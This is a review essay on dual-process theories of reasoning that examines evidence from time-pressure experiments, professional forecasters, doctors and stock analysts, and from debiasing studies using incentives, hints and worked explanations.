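Researchers could distinguish the models by stopping people at different moments and making them give whichever answer they favour at that point. The table shows the expected results for conflict problems in an invented example. The single process has the same head start and rate as before (*x*₀ = −0.5 and *v* = 0.5). The two-process version has no head start. Intuition pushes towards the wrong answer at a rate of 1 for the first half unit of time, then deliberation pushes towards the correct one at a rate of 0.5.

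| Time before answering | One process with a head start | Intuition, then deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% correct | 38% correct |
| 0.5 | 36% correct | 24% correct |
| 1 | 50% correct | 40% correct |
| 4 | 77% correct | 73% correct |

In the one-process model, accuracy is lowest at the start and rises steadily. In the two-process model, it starts near 50%, falls while people rely on intuition, and recovers once they start to deliberate. The models are hard to tell apart after four units of time, so an experiment with a single long deadline would do little to distinguish them.

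A fall followed by a recovery would still not be conclusive if people had read the stereotype before the numbers. Researchers would have to make both equally quick to take in, or track where people look.

The distribution of response times offers another test. Suppose each answer comes from one of two processes, and time pressure changes only how often each process runs. The distribution in every condition would then be a blend of the same two curves, and all the blends would pass through any point where those two curves cross. There is no reason to expect a shared crossing point if a single process just stops sooner. The test fails, though, if time pressure also speeds up the two processes themselves.

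### Fitting the models to reasoning problems

*Computational models of dual system reasoning* (Purcell, Beucler and colleagues, 2025) compared six models using data from two-response studies, including Bago and De Neys's 2017 experiments. All six were *race models*, in which evidence for the logical answer and evidence for the tempting answer build up separately until one reaches a boundary.

The simplest model used the same settings for the hurried first answer and the unhurried final one. Others let settings change between the two answers, such as how fast evidence built up or how strongly one answer inhibited the other. In a third group, the change depended on how confident people were in their first answer.

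The simplest model fit about 70% of people best. A minority were best fit by a model in which confidence in the first answer changed the boundary for the second, much as Braem and colleagues would expect. Purcell and colleagues conclude that the same mechanisms may underlie intuition and deliberation. De Neys is a co-author, so the result does not come from committed opponents of dual-system theory.

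The finding is preliminary. Purcell and colleagues used a score that penalises a model for each extra setting, which favours simple models when there is little data. People in the 2017 experiments answered only 16 problems each, so a change in settings would have to be fairly large to outweigh the penalty.

### Choosing stocks

A larger set of choices per person gives a better chance of detecting a change in strategy. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, asked 128 people to make 60 choices between two imaginary stocks. Four experts predicted whether each stock would do well, and participants could see how often each expert had been right. One choice looked like this:

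| Expert's past accuracy | Stock A | Stock B |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | + | + |
| 87% | + | − |
| 76% | − | + |
| 60% | − | + |

The first expert likes both stocks, so doesn't help. Someone who uses Tallying picks B, which has three plus signs to A's two. Someone who uses Take-the-Best follows the second expert and picks A. If the experts' errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives odds of 87/13 for A from the second expert, and 76/24 × 60/40 for B from the other two. Together, these favour A, but only by about 1.4 to 1.

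People could also add up the predictions after weighting them by accuracy, which takes several steps. Forst and Glöckner compared these three strategies with *parallel constraint satisfaction*, a process that considers all the evidence at once. It uses a network in which each expert and each stock has a level of activation:

1. The experts' activation depends on their accuracy. In the version with fixed settings, an expert who is right 87% of the time starts with 12 times the input of one who is right 60% of the time.
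2. Activation spreads from the experts to the stocks, raising those they recommend and lowering those they don't, while the two stocks inhibit each other.
3. Activation also spreads back. As one stock pulls ahead, the experts who favour it gain activation and those who oppose it lose some.
4. This repeats until the network settles, and the stock with more activation wins.

The number of rounds before the network settles predicts how long the person will take, and the final difference between the stocks predicts their confidence. The network settles quickly if the experts mostly agree, but weighted addition should take about the same time in every case because there are always eight symbols to process.

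Forst and Glöckner told half the participants to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other half to decide consciously and take their time. Neither group had a deadline. The researchers then worked out which model best fitted each person's choices, response times and confidence.

| | Told to be intuitive | Told to deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 5.6 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
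| Choices that agreed with Bayes' rule | 87% | 91% |
| Best fit: parallel constraint satisfaction | 63% of people | 54% |
| Best fit: weighted addition | 24% | 33% |
| Best fit: a simpler heuristic | 13% | 13% |

Deliberation improved people's choices without a detectable change in strategy. The parallel constraint satisfaction model also predicted response times and confidence better among those who deliberated, but its predictions should have been worse if they had switched to step-by-step calculation. Perhaps deliberation helped people weight the experts more appropriately or catch misreadings.

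Failing to detect a change does not show that there was none. The share of people whose choices fitted weighted addition was 9 percentage points higher in the deliberation group, the direction a two-process theory predicts. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance with about 60 people in each group, but it could also be real. The strategies are also hard to tell apart, since each agreed with at least 80% of people's choices on average. When the researchers tested the models on choices they had held back, more than half of the people whose choices had fitted weighted addition fitted parallel constraint satisfaction better.

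Forst and Glöckner did not include a drift-diffusion model, so the experiment can't show which single process is the better explanation. In a simple drift-diffusion model, evidence keeps its weight as it accumulates, whereas in parallel constraint satisfaction, people come to think less of an expert who disagrees with the stock they are starting to favour. Forst and Glöckner cite other studies in which people re-evaluated the evidence this way while deciding.

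A second experiment compared people with different CRT scores, rather than people given different instructions. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) reports on 249 people who each made 250 choices based on several cues of differing accuracy, and 16 choices between gambles. Those with higher CRT scores chose better, but parallel constraint satisfaction best explained how both high and low scorers chose. The high scorers seemed to use the same process more consistently.

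Neither experiment included a cue designed to mislead. Every expert in the stock task was right more often than not, so a quick impression of all the evidence was usually a good guide, and people who decided intuitively agreed with Bayes' rule 87% of the time. In the Linda and bat-and-ball problems, a quick impression leads most people to the wrong answer. A process that is good at weighing relevant evidence may not be the one that rejects a tempting answer, and nobody has yet run the same comparison on problems where the tempting answer is wrong.

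## Do professionals who analyse evidence show the same pattern?

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers, and someone else had already decided what they should compare and how much data they would see. People who analyse evidence for a living make those decisions themselves. These are *analytic choices*, and they come in at least four kinds:

- **What to compare.** A psychologist has three measures of anxiety and three of dependency, which gives nine possible correlations between the two. Even if none is real, there is about a 37% chance that at least one will look statistically significant (if the nine are independent).
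- **How much data to collect.** A researcher expects a correlation of 0.35 and has to decide how many people to test.
- **When to stop.** Four of the first five infants in a study prefer the same toy. If infants chose at random, a split at least that uneven would occur three times in eight.
- **What to conclude.** A repeat of an experiment gives a weaker result in the same direction, and the researcher has to decide whether it supports the original.

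All four examples are adapted from *Belief in the law of small numbers* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1971), a survey of research psychologists and the pair's first joint study of intuitive judgement.

### Psychologists who trusted small samples

Tversky and Kahneman handed out questionnaires at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association. One question described an experiment on 20 people that had confirmed the researcher's theory with a just-significant result (*z* = 2.23). Respondents estimated the probability that, if the researcher tested 10 more people, this second group would give a significant result by itself on a one-tailed test.

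Here *z* is the size of the observed effect divided by its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary from sample to sample. If the true effect is exactly as large as the one observed, the expected *z* shrinks with the square root of the sample size:

expected *z* = 2.23 × √(10/20) ≈ 1.58

The second group needs a *z* of at least 1.645 to be significant. Its expected *z* is 1.577, with a standard deviation of 1, so the chance of success is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 − 1.577 = 0.068, which is about 47%. Allowing for uncertainty about the true effect, with all sizes treated as equally likely beforehand, raises this only to 48%.

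The median answer was 85%, and only 9 of the 84 respondents gave a figure between 40% and 60%. For 85% to be right, the researcher would have to test about 29 new people instead of 10, or the true effect would have to be about 1.7 times as large as the one observed.

The psychologists also gave too much weight to non-significant replications. In another question, a doctoral student had found a surprising effect in 40 animals (*t* = 2.70), then repeated the study with 20 more and got a non-significant result in the same direction (*t* = 1.24). The most popular advice, from 30 of 77 respondents, was to look for an explanation of the difference. But chance could easily produce a difference of that size, and the second result strengthened the evidence for the effect.

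These errors follow from expecting a small sample to resemble the population closely, as in the hospital problem. They were mostly in one direction, so they were a bias rather than noise. Ignorance probably doesn't explain them either. In a paper with the psychologist Gary Klein, Kahneman later recalled that the respondents included two people who had written statistics textbooks, and that they had failed to apply rules they certainly knew.

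Tversky and Kahneman mention no time limit, so time pressure is not an obvious cause either, though people may have filled in the questionnaire quickly between talks. Peer Community In, a scientific review platform, called the original article "shockingly sparse" on its methods when it assessed a plan to replicate the survey.

There is better evidence that the mistake affected real research. Tversky and Kahneman cite Jacob Cohen's 1962 review of a year's articles in one psychology journal, which found that the average study had a 48% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Researchers would have about that chance if they chose a sample just large enough to make the correlation they expected significant. For a correlation of 0.35, that is 33 people. But the correlation in the sample is about as likely to fall below 0.35 as above it, so about half of such studies would fail to reach significance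 even when the researcher was right.

### Doctors in a hurry

Doctors often work under time pressure. On the usual dual-system account of diagnosis, one or more possible illnesses come to mind early (System 1), and the doctor then checks them against the rest of the evidence (System 2). On this account, time pressure should cut the checking short.

*The Influence of Time Pressure on Diagnostic Accuracy among Medical Residents* (ALQahtani, 2021) includes a case in which the obvious diagnosis is wrong. A 38-year-old man who has had ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, for 12 years comes to hospital with bloody diarrhoea. This looks like a flare-up of the colitis, but the severe diarrhoea began after six days of antibiotics. The correct diagnosis is pseudomembranous colitis, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on.

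The largest of the experiments on doctors found no harm from speed. Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, gave 20 written cases to Canadian residents, who are qualified doctors training in a speciality. They told the 96 residents tested in 2010 to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the 108 tested in 2011 to be careful and thorough. The researchers assigned the pace by year rather than at random.

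ALQahtani's thesis includes two experiments with medical residents in Saudi Arabia. In the first, published separately as *The Influence of Time Pressure and Case Complexity on Physicians* (2016), the hurried group saw coloured bars on the screen suggesting that they were behind schedule. The difference in speed between the groups was only 12 seconds per case and could have been due to chance, so the experiment hardly tested the effect of hurrying.

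The second experiment, also first published in 2016, randomly assigned residents to two groups and put one under stronger time pressure than the first experiment had. The 23 residents in that group read instructions to imagine a busy emergency room. After each case they saw a message about their progress, some warning that they were, for example, "much behind schedule". The messages did not depend on how fast they worked, and there was no real deadline. The other 19 residents saw no mention of time.

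| Experiment | Seconds per case, fast and slow groups | Diagnostic score, fast and slow groups |
|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | 69 and 89 | 44.5% and 45.0% |
| ALQahtani, first experiment, simple cases | No clear difference | 80% and 81% |
| ALQahtani, first experiment, complex cases | No clear difference | 25% and 26% |
| ALQahtani, second experiment | 96 and 152 | 33% and 51% |

The 18-point drop in the second experiment is large, but with 42 people its true size is very uncertain. ALQahtani suggests that the time pressure was stronger than in the Canadian study, and that time pressure does the most harm when cases are moderately difficult and doctors are moderately experienced. The difference between the groups was not significant on the four hardest cases, and time pressure had no detectable effect among the more experienced half of the residents.

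Both comparisons were made after the results were in and used only part of the data. The comparison for hard cases (*p* = 0.08) is weak evidence that hurrying makes no difference to those cases. The suggestion about experience has some outside support from *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning* (Monteiro, Sherbino and Ilgen, 2015), which randomly assigned residents and emergency physicians to instructions to work quickly or slowly. The experienced physicians were quicker and more accurate than the residents, and the instructions did not significantly affect either group's accuracy.

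### Bias, ignorance or too few ideas?

If hurried doctors make more mistakes because they accept the first diagnosis that comes to mind, they should more often choose the tempting wrong answer, such as a flare-up for the man with colitis. ALQahtani scored each diagnosis only as right, partly right or wrong, so the hurried doctors' lower scores could come from more bias or from more carelessness.

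In the Canadian study, lack of knowledge seems to have mattered more than haste. Residents who did better on their licensing examination also diagnosed more cases correctly. Wrong diagnoses took 17 seconds longer on average than correct ones, which doesn't fit well with the idea that most errors come from jumping to conclusions. The comparison isn't decisive, though, because residents within each group set their own pace, and difficult cases both take longer and produce more mistakes.

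A later experiment, reported in *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure*, suggests another explanation. ALQahtani, Rotgans and Mamede (2018) randomly assigned 75 residents to work with or without time pressure. The hurried group did worse, felt more stress and thought of fewer possible diagnoses.

A hurried doctor might therefore miss the bowel infection because it never comes to mind, rather than because there was no time to check the first idea. On the usual account, System 1 produces candidate diagnoses, and hurry is supposed to leave System 1 intact. A defender of the theory could reply that searching for a third or fourth possibility takes deliberation. On either account, the doctor would lack the alternative that could conflict with the first idea.

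### Forecasters who took longer

Intelligence analysts estimate how likely events are, often with incomplete evidence. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 volunteers who did a similar task in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. All had at least a bachelor's degree. Over two years they gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test within the next few months.

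The tournament measured error with the *Brier score*, the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it occurs, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible outcomes would have scored 0.53 on average, and the volunteers averaged 0.30.

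Mellers and colleagues then examined what distinguished the better forecasters. A negative correlation in the table means that people who scored higher on that quality tended to make smaller errors, after adjusting for question difficulty.

| Quality | Correlation with error |
|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | −0.49 |
| Time spent before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Score on a test of pattern reasoning | −0.23 |
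| Political knowledge (two tests) | −0.18 and −0.20 |
| Score on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) | −0.15 |

Time spent predicted accuracy better than the CRT did, but it accounts for only about 9% of the variation between people (the square of 0.30). The forecasters chose how long to take, and those who took longer may have been more interested in politics or may have used the time to look things up. The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to teams, and team members took longer and forecast better. The link between time and accuracy was less than half as strong once these and other differences were taken into account.

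People who scored higher on the CRT spent, if anything, slightly less time on their forecasts (a correlation of −0.09), so a high score is a poor measure of time spent thinking.

The link with the number of forecasts is the strongest in the table, but it arises because someone who revises a forecast in the tenth week knows more than they did in the first. When Mellers and colleagues used only each person's first forecast, this link disappeared, while the link with time spent remained.

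None of this shows what kind of error the slower forecasters avoided, because the Brier score combines errors from bias, ignorance and noise into a single number.

A 2014 study by Valerie Reyna and others, cited by Mellers and colleagues, provides more direct evidence of bias in working intelligence analysts. The analysts were more susceptible to framing effects than college students or other adults. This shows that training and experience did not protect them, but the study compared professions and not levels of time pressure, so it provides little evidence about the effect of deadlines.

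Analysts can also have a reason to favour one conclusion. According to Mellers and colleagues, they become more willing to raise an alarm after being blamed for missing a threat, as with the attacks of September 11, 2001, and less willing after being blamed for a false alarm, as with Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. This shift is systematic, but it may be a deliberate response to the consequences of each kind of mistake.

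### Stock analysts late in a busy day

Stock analysts offer a rare chance to study professionals at their real work, because their forecasts can be checked against the earnings companies later report. *Decision fatigue and heuristic analyst forecasts* (Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues, 2019) examines whether forecasts get worse as an analyst issues more of them in a day. The 2018 working-paper version covers 386,924 forecasts from 2002 to 2015. About two-thirds were the analyst's only forecast that day, so comparisons within a day rely on the remaining third.

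Hirshleifer and colleagues measured how accurate each forecast was compared with other analysts' forecasts for the same company. Accuracy fell by 0.067 standard deviations for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the forecast's place in the analyst's order that day. If the logarithm is natural, the second forecast was about 0.05 standard deviations less accurate than the first, and the fifth about 0.11 less. These differences are small, but they are between forecasts made by the same analyst on the same day.

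Analysts also seemed to take more shortcuts. Between the first and second forecasts of the day, the share that repeated the analyst's previous figure rose by 6.4 percentage points. The share that moved from the analyst's previous figure towards other analysts' average forecast rose by 2.3 points, but the share of round numbers rose by only 0.3 points. Hirshleifer and colleagues interpret this as tired analysts switching from System 2 to System 1.

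However, they did not measure which kind of thinking the analysts used. Repeating an old forecast may be a heuristic or a sensible choice for someone with nothing new to add. The accuracy measure doesn't show whether a forecast was too high or too low, so it can't separate bias from noise.

The analysts also chose the order of their forecasts. If they began with the companies they knew best, their later forecasts would be less accurate and closer to everyone else's even without fatigue. Hirshleifer and colleagues got similar results after leaving out forecasts that followed an earnings announcement, but they accept that they can't rule out this explanation. Jiao (2024), in *Managing decision fatigue*, adds that some companies matter more to an analyst's career and that analysts manage their fatigue strategically with this in mind, so the order is far from random.

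Fatigue also differs from time pressure. The theory that decisions use up a limited mental resource is itself in doubt, because a large experiment across many laboratories found no clear sign of the effect. The stock-market data are consistent with dual-system theory, but they are therefore only indirect evidence about hurried judgement.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

Some experts judge very well in a hurry. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein tried to explain why. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts who succeed, and Kahneman had spent much of his studying intuitive mistakes. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

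Klein's best-known subjects were fire commanders, who had no time to compare options. They usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and used it if they saw no problem. If they saw one, they adjusted the plan or moved on to the next. In dual-system terms, System 1 supplies the plan and System 2 runs the imagined test. The commander's first idea differs from a student's answer of "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem because it draws on more than a decade of experience with fires.

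Kahneman and Klein conclude that intuition becomes skilled only under two conditions:

1. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues. A building that is about to collapse probably gives some sign of it. A share price probably offers no such sign, because if public information could predict its rise, traders would already have bid it up.
2. People must have the opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

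Confidence does not make up for the lack of either condition, and feedback can mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands in between, so he gave them the disease he predicted.

The table applies the two conditions to the professionals above. Most entries are inferences, since Kahneman and Klein did not assess these tasks.

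| Task | Is the environment regular? | Is feedback quick and clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a sample size | Yes, the laws of chance are exact | No, researchers can explain a failed repeat away |
| Diagnosing a common illness | Often | Sometimes, if the doctor learns what happened to the patient |
| Forecasting political events months ahead | Partly | Yes in the tournament, often absent in intelligence work |
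| Forecasting a company's earnings | Partly | Clear but slow, since the forecasts are for a year ahead |

Experienced psychologists also trusted small samples too much. Tversky and Kahneman argued in 1971 that research experience would not correct this error, because a researcher who finds a reason for every surprising result never notices the role of chance. Even a reliable statistical rule can therefore fail to become intuitive.

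The second row fits what Kahneman and Klein call *fractionated expertise*, in which a person is expert in some parts of a job but not others. An auditor may be good at judging unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. If doctors are similar, hurry should do little harm to diagnoses they recognise and more to those they have to work out, which would make the mixed results from the experiments less surprising. No experiment above tested this by measuring beforehand which illnesses each doctor had learned to recognise.

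Without such a measurement, the conditions can become circular, as cue strength does when researchers infer it from people's answers. Kahneman and Klein infer that long-term political events are unpredictable partly because experts predicted them no better than newspaper readers did. But forecasters in the tournament beat chance over periods of months, and the best early performers tended to stay ahead for two years, so politics is not uniformly unpredictable.

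Experts also make errors that have no consistent direction. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality-test scores. He fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements, based on how much weight the clinician gave each score. When applied to new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. A formula copies a clinician's biases but always gives the same answer for the same scores, so the clinicians must have lost accuracy through inconsistency, or noise, which a theory about tempting cues doesn't explain.

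### Where professional advice assumes the theory

Guidance for professionals often treats the two systems as established. The US Institute of Medicine's report on diagnostic error, for example, drew heavily on studies of bias in human reasoning. Norman, Monteiro and colleagues object in a 2017 review that much of this evidence came from psychology students answering questions that required no expertise. They also point out that the Institute did not examine the evidence on bias in doctors' own reasoning. Researchers can induce some biases in doctors in experiments, but it is not well established how often those biases cause real diagnostic errors.

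Teaching materials have the same gap. *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, by Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues, describes dual-process theory as a valid model of how emergency doctors think. Geoff Norman co-wrote that review, but in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (2024) he argues that the two processes are not essential to diagnosis. On this view, errors occur when doctors can't retrieve the right knowledge, and thinking seems fast or slow depending on what they retrieve.

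Managers at the hedge fund Voss Capital told investors that they encourage staff to take frequent breaks, and even to nap or meditate, to avoid overusing System 1. Hirshleifer and colleagues quote this as a sign that professionals worry about tired decisions. Their study compared forecasts by the order in which analysts issued them each day, but did not test whether breaks make analysts more accurate.

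## Does slowing down correct the error?

If people make mistakes because they don't check their intuitions, they should do better when they take more time or try harder. A warning that the intuitive answer is wrong should help even more. But if they don't know the rule, or don't see that it applies, someone may have to explain it to them. Psychologists and economists have tested all three remedies, mostly on the classic problems.

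### A month's income for a correct answer

Lawson and colleagues found that telling people to reflect helped little, but people can easily ignore an instruction. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 students in Nairobi a much stronger reason to try. Each student answered two questions without a bonus, then two questions of a different kind for a bonus. The bonus was randomly set at either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 (about $130), more than the median student's monthly income. The students had 100 minutes, and nobody used all of it.

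In one question, students had to estimate how likely a woman with a positive screening test is to have breast cancer. In the problem, 1% of women screened at the age of 40 have the disease, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do about 95 of the other 990. The answer is 8 in 103, or about 8%. An easier version gave the counts and a diagram instead of percentages. Students also answered two questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) or two versions of Wason's card puzzle, one abstract and one about checking for under-age drinkers in a bar.

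| Problem | Seconds per question, small bonus | Extra seconds, large bonus | Correct, small bonus | Change, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRT | 157 | 56 | 38% | +10 points |
| Base rates as percentages | 303 | 142 | 11% | −3 points |
| Base rates as counts | 369 | 191 | 25% | +8 points |
| Card puzzle, abstract | 175 | 52 | 19% | −5 points |
| Card puzzle, drinkers | 106 | 29 | 59% | +3 points |

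The large bonus made students work about 39% longer, but only the improvement on the CRT was statistically significant. Students got 34% of the CRT questions right without a bonus and 48% with the large one, though order may explain part of this rise because everyone answered the unpaid questions first. Anchoring did not shrink. Students' estimates were about 5 higher when an arbitrary number was 10 higher, whichever bonus they could win.

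The evidence that slowing down doesn't help much is stronger for some problems than for others. The data rule out a gain of more than 4 points on the base-rate problems with percentages and more than 3 points on the abstract card puzzle. But the true gain could be as large as 18 points on the base-rate problems with counts and 14 points on the card puzzle about drinkers, so extra effort may help somewhat when the problem is already set out clearly.

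Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps when people can easily show that the tempting answer is wrong. In the bat-and-ball problem, one addition rules out "10 cents". People have no such check for "80%" in the cancer problem, where they have to realize that the healthy women matter. Among students offered the same bonus, an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more accuracy.

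Specialists expected effort to help much more. Given the results without a bonus, 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students predicted on average that the small bonus would improve performance by about 25% and the large one by another 25%.

People also make more effort when they have to write down their reasons. In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research*, Isler and Yilmaz (2022) report that this raised scores on a second version of the CRT in their earlier online experiment. But in their 2022 experiment, people who had to justify each answer spent a median of 389 seconds on the test questions, compared with 93 seconds for people who had no special instructions.

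### Telling people that they are wrong

Because "10 cents" is so easy to check, Frederick thought in 2005 that "catching [the] error is tantamount to solving the problem" (quoted in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*). If he was right, a hint should be enough for almost everyone to solve it.

Meyer and Frederick's 59 studies show that slowing down does not always correct the error. *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces two of their versions of the problem. A bat and ball cost $110 together, the bat costs $100 more than the ball, and the tempting answer for the ball's price is $10. In one version, people read a hint to consider whether the answer could be $5, and most still answered $10. In the other, people were told that the answer was $5 and to enter 5, and 23% still got it wrong.

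The 23% probably reflects inattention more than stubbornness, since copying a number takes no reasoning. The blog's author also wonders whether some people were joking, and wanted to see a version with payment. The Nairobi experiment partly addresses this, because students there still made many mistakes on the bat-and-ball problem with a month's income at stake. But those students got no hints, so people might still take a hint more seriously if they were paid.

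Meyer and Frederick also told people that 10 was wrong and let them try again. They call those who solve the problem at once "reflective", those who correct themselves after the warning "careless", and those who still can't or won't find the answer "hopeless". If people erred only because they didn't check their answer, nearly everyone who erred would be "careless". According to *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, almost half of the online participants kept their answer after learning that it was wrong.

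Meyer describes an experiment that suggests why in *The perks of having second thoughts*, an article from the business school at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, where he works. One group was told that a bat cost $100 and a ball cost $10. The other had to work out both prices from the standard bat-and-ball problem, and most arrived at the same two numbers. Meyer and Frederick then asked everyone whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone in the first group thought so, but three-quarters of those who had produced the numbers themselves tried to argue that the prices did differ by $100.

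Weak arithmetic can't explain this. Most people in the second group produced those numbers, so if they were just bad at subtraction, many people in the first group should have failed too. People can apparently build a mistaken answer into the check that should expose it. They have already accepted $100 and $10 as a solution, and they know a solution must have a difference of $100, so they look for a way to make the difference $100. In the default-interventionist model, errors usually come from too little deliberation, but here people deliberate to defend their intuition.

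The second group had just read that the bat cost $100 more than the ball, so some people may instead have repeated that statement without looking at their own numbers. Either way, asking people to check their work would not have helped them much.

This also explains why hurrying and slowing down can have unequal effects. Meyer reports that time pressure greatly reduces the number of people who solve the bat-and-ball problem, while encouraging people to take longer has little effect. If 30 people in 100 would solve it at their own pace and the other 70 would defend "10 cents" however long they thought, a deadline could prevent up to 30 correct answers, but extra time would add none.

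### Explaining the solution

Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From bias to sound intuiting*, explained to people why they were wrong instead of only telling them so. Their explanation of the bat-and-ball problem gave the correct answer, mentioned the usual wrong one, and added up the prices to show that only the correct one fits. It contained no algebra and no shortcut such as "halve your first answer". In the larger of their two main experiments, people tried three problems of this type and read an explanation after each, which took less than five minutes in total. A control group tried the same problems without explanations. Before and after, both groups solved new versions using the two-response procedure, giving their first answer within eight seconds while keeping a pattern in memory.

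In *Adieu Bias*, Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024) used the same method with 147 French speakers and added base-rate and conjunction problems. Deadlines for first answers ranged from three to eight seconds. The table shows how many conflict problems people got right.

| Group | First answer, before | First answer, after | Final answer, before | Final answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boissin and colleagues, trained | 8% | 54% | 15% | 63% |
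| Boissin and colleagues, control | 5% | 11% | 6% | 12% |
| Franiatte and colleagues, trained | 38% | 83% | 52% | 84% |
| Franiatte and colleagues, control | 33% | 39% | 43% | 44% |

In both studies, training raised the accuracy of hurried answers by about 40 points beyond the improvement in the control groups. Neither money nor encouragement had nearly as large an effect in the other experiments. Because participants were randomly assigned to receive the explanations, the result is also stronger evidence than the link Lawson and colleagues found between knowing a rule and solving the problems that need it.

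In the French study, having time to reconsider raised scores by 14 percentage points before training, but by only about one point afterwards. In the 2021 experiment, extra time raised scores by 7 points before training and 9 after it. The explanation helped people in a hurry in both studies, but it removed nearly all the disadvantage of hurrying only in the French one.

Boissin and colleagues conclude that trained people intuit the right answer. Meyer's objection to earlier studies of correct intuitions also applies here, because quickly using a method one has just learned is different from intuiting the answer. This distinction is important for dual-system theory, but it matters much less to someone who has to answer correctly within eight seconds.

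Explanations work well even where hints fail. Franiatte and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which telling people only whether they were right had no significant effect on accuracy in bat-and-ball problems. An explanation adds a correct solution that people can compare with their own. Boissin and colleagues argue that educated adults must already know the necessary algebra, since nobody could learn it from scratch in five minutes, and only need to see that it applies. Even so, 32% of the trained group in the larger experiment kept giving wrong answers. These people may resemble Meyer and Frederick's "hopeless" group.

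The training may have helped even when people still answered wrongly, by making them less sure of their answers, since someone who doubts an answer can ask a colleague. Before the training, trained participants were about 5 points less confident in wrong hurried answers than in correct answers to no-conflict problems. After it, they were 30 points less confident. But the smaller experiment did not show a significant change of this kind.

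### How long it lasts and how far it reaches

Two months later, Boissin and colleagues retested 34 of the 47 trained people. Their accuracy on hurried answers was 6% before training, 58% straight afterwards and 40% at the retest. Their accuracy on final answers was 12%, 66% and 52%. They had lost roughly a third of the gain in hurried answers and a quarter of the gain in final ones. A second training session raised accuracy to 70% for hurried answers and 75% for final ones, higher than after the first. Franiatte and colleagues did not retest anyone.

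The benefit did not extend far beyond the problem people had practised. Boissin and colleagues tried a variant that asked for the price of one ball if a bat and two balls cost $2.60 together and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls. The tempting answer is 60 cents, and halving it gives 30, but the correct answer is 15. Trained people improved by 23 points on their hurried answers, compared with 6 points in the control group, so some had learned more than just to halve the first answer that came to mind. But on other CRT-style questions, such as how long 40 carpenters need to make 40 chairs, they improved no more than the control group.

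With groups of 995 and 5, people could learn from the base-rate training simply to choose the larger group. That rule works on every problem in the French study, including the no-conflict ones, because the larger group is always the right answer. It would fail with 700 nurses and 300 writers if the description fit a much larger share of writers than nurses. Similarly, people could solve the conjunction problems by avoiding any option with "and" in it. A proper test would include problems in which the description should outweigh the base rate, to check whether training replaces one bias with another.

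### Drawing attention to the base rate

*An indirect debiasing method* reports experiments that used priming, which is quicker than an explanation, to remind people of the attribute that the question was really about. People then chose the tray with 9% winning marbles less often. They also neglected base rates less, but only if their working memory was free. When they had to do another task at the same time, the priming made no difference.

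Priming effects have often failed to replicate, so these results need repeating. If they hold up, reminders have a weakness, because people must still work out the answer and have little capacity to do so when hurried. By contrast, people who read Boissin and colleagues' explanations improved even while remembering a pattern.

People judging medical evidence also need to consider base rates, because a useless drug can seem to work if most patients recover anyway. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* describes four experiments in which people read for a few minutes about why to compare patients who took a treatment with those who didn't. It reports that the reading modestly reduced false beliefs in the treatment, most of all when people saw the results in summary form.

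In two of the experiments, people chose which patients to treat. Those who had read the instructions treated fewer, which gave them more untreated patients for comparison, and this seemed to account for the benefit. The instructions are a rare example of a remedy that improves an analytic choice (what data to collect) as well as the final judgement.

### Analysing figures to a deadline

Suppose an analyst has an hour to assess a loan of $100 that the borrower repays at $10 a month for a year. The interest rate is about 2.9% a month, which compounds to 41.3% a year. The analyst may instead answer 20%, because the repayments total $120, and overlook that the borrower gives back much of the money long before the year ends. Meyer predicts that people will make this mistake and keep making it even after someone points out the early repayments. He and Frederick have not tested that prediction.

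Another hour would help an analyst who already intended to calculate the rate properly, but it would do little for one who was satisfied with 20%. A general warning to be careful would probably do little too. It might be better to give the figures to a colleague who had no part in producing them, because people in Meyer and Frederick's experiment easily saw that $100 and $10 don't differ by $100 when the numbers were not their own answer. However, this suggestion is an inference from one very simple subtraction.

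For recurring mistakes, a short explanation before the deadline looks most promising, with a refresher every month or two. Each type of mistake would need its own explanation, and the analyst would still have to recognise which rule a new problem needs. The training studies hardly tested that skill, because people practised one type of problem and were then tested on more of the same type.

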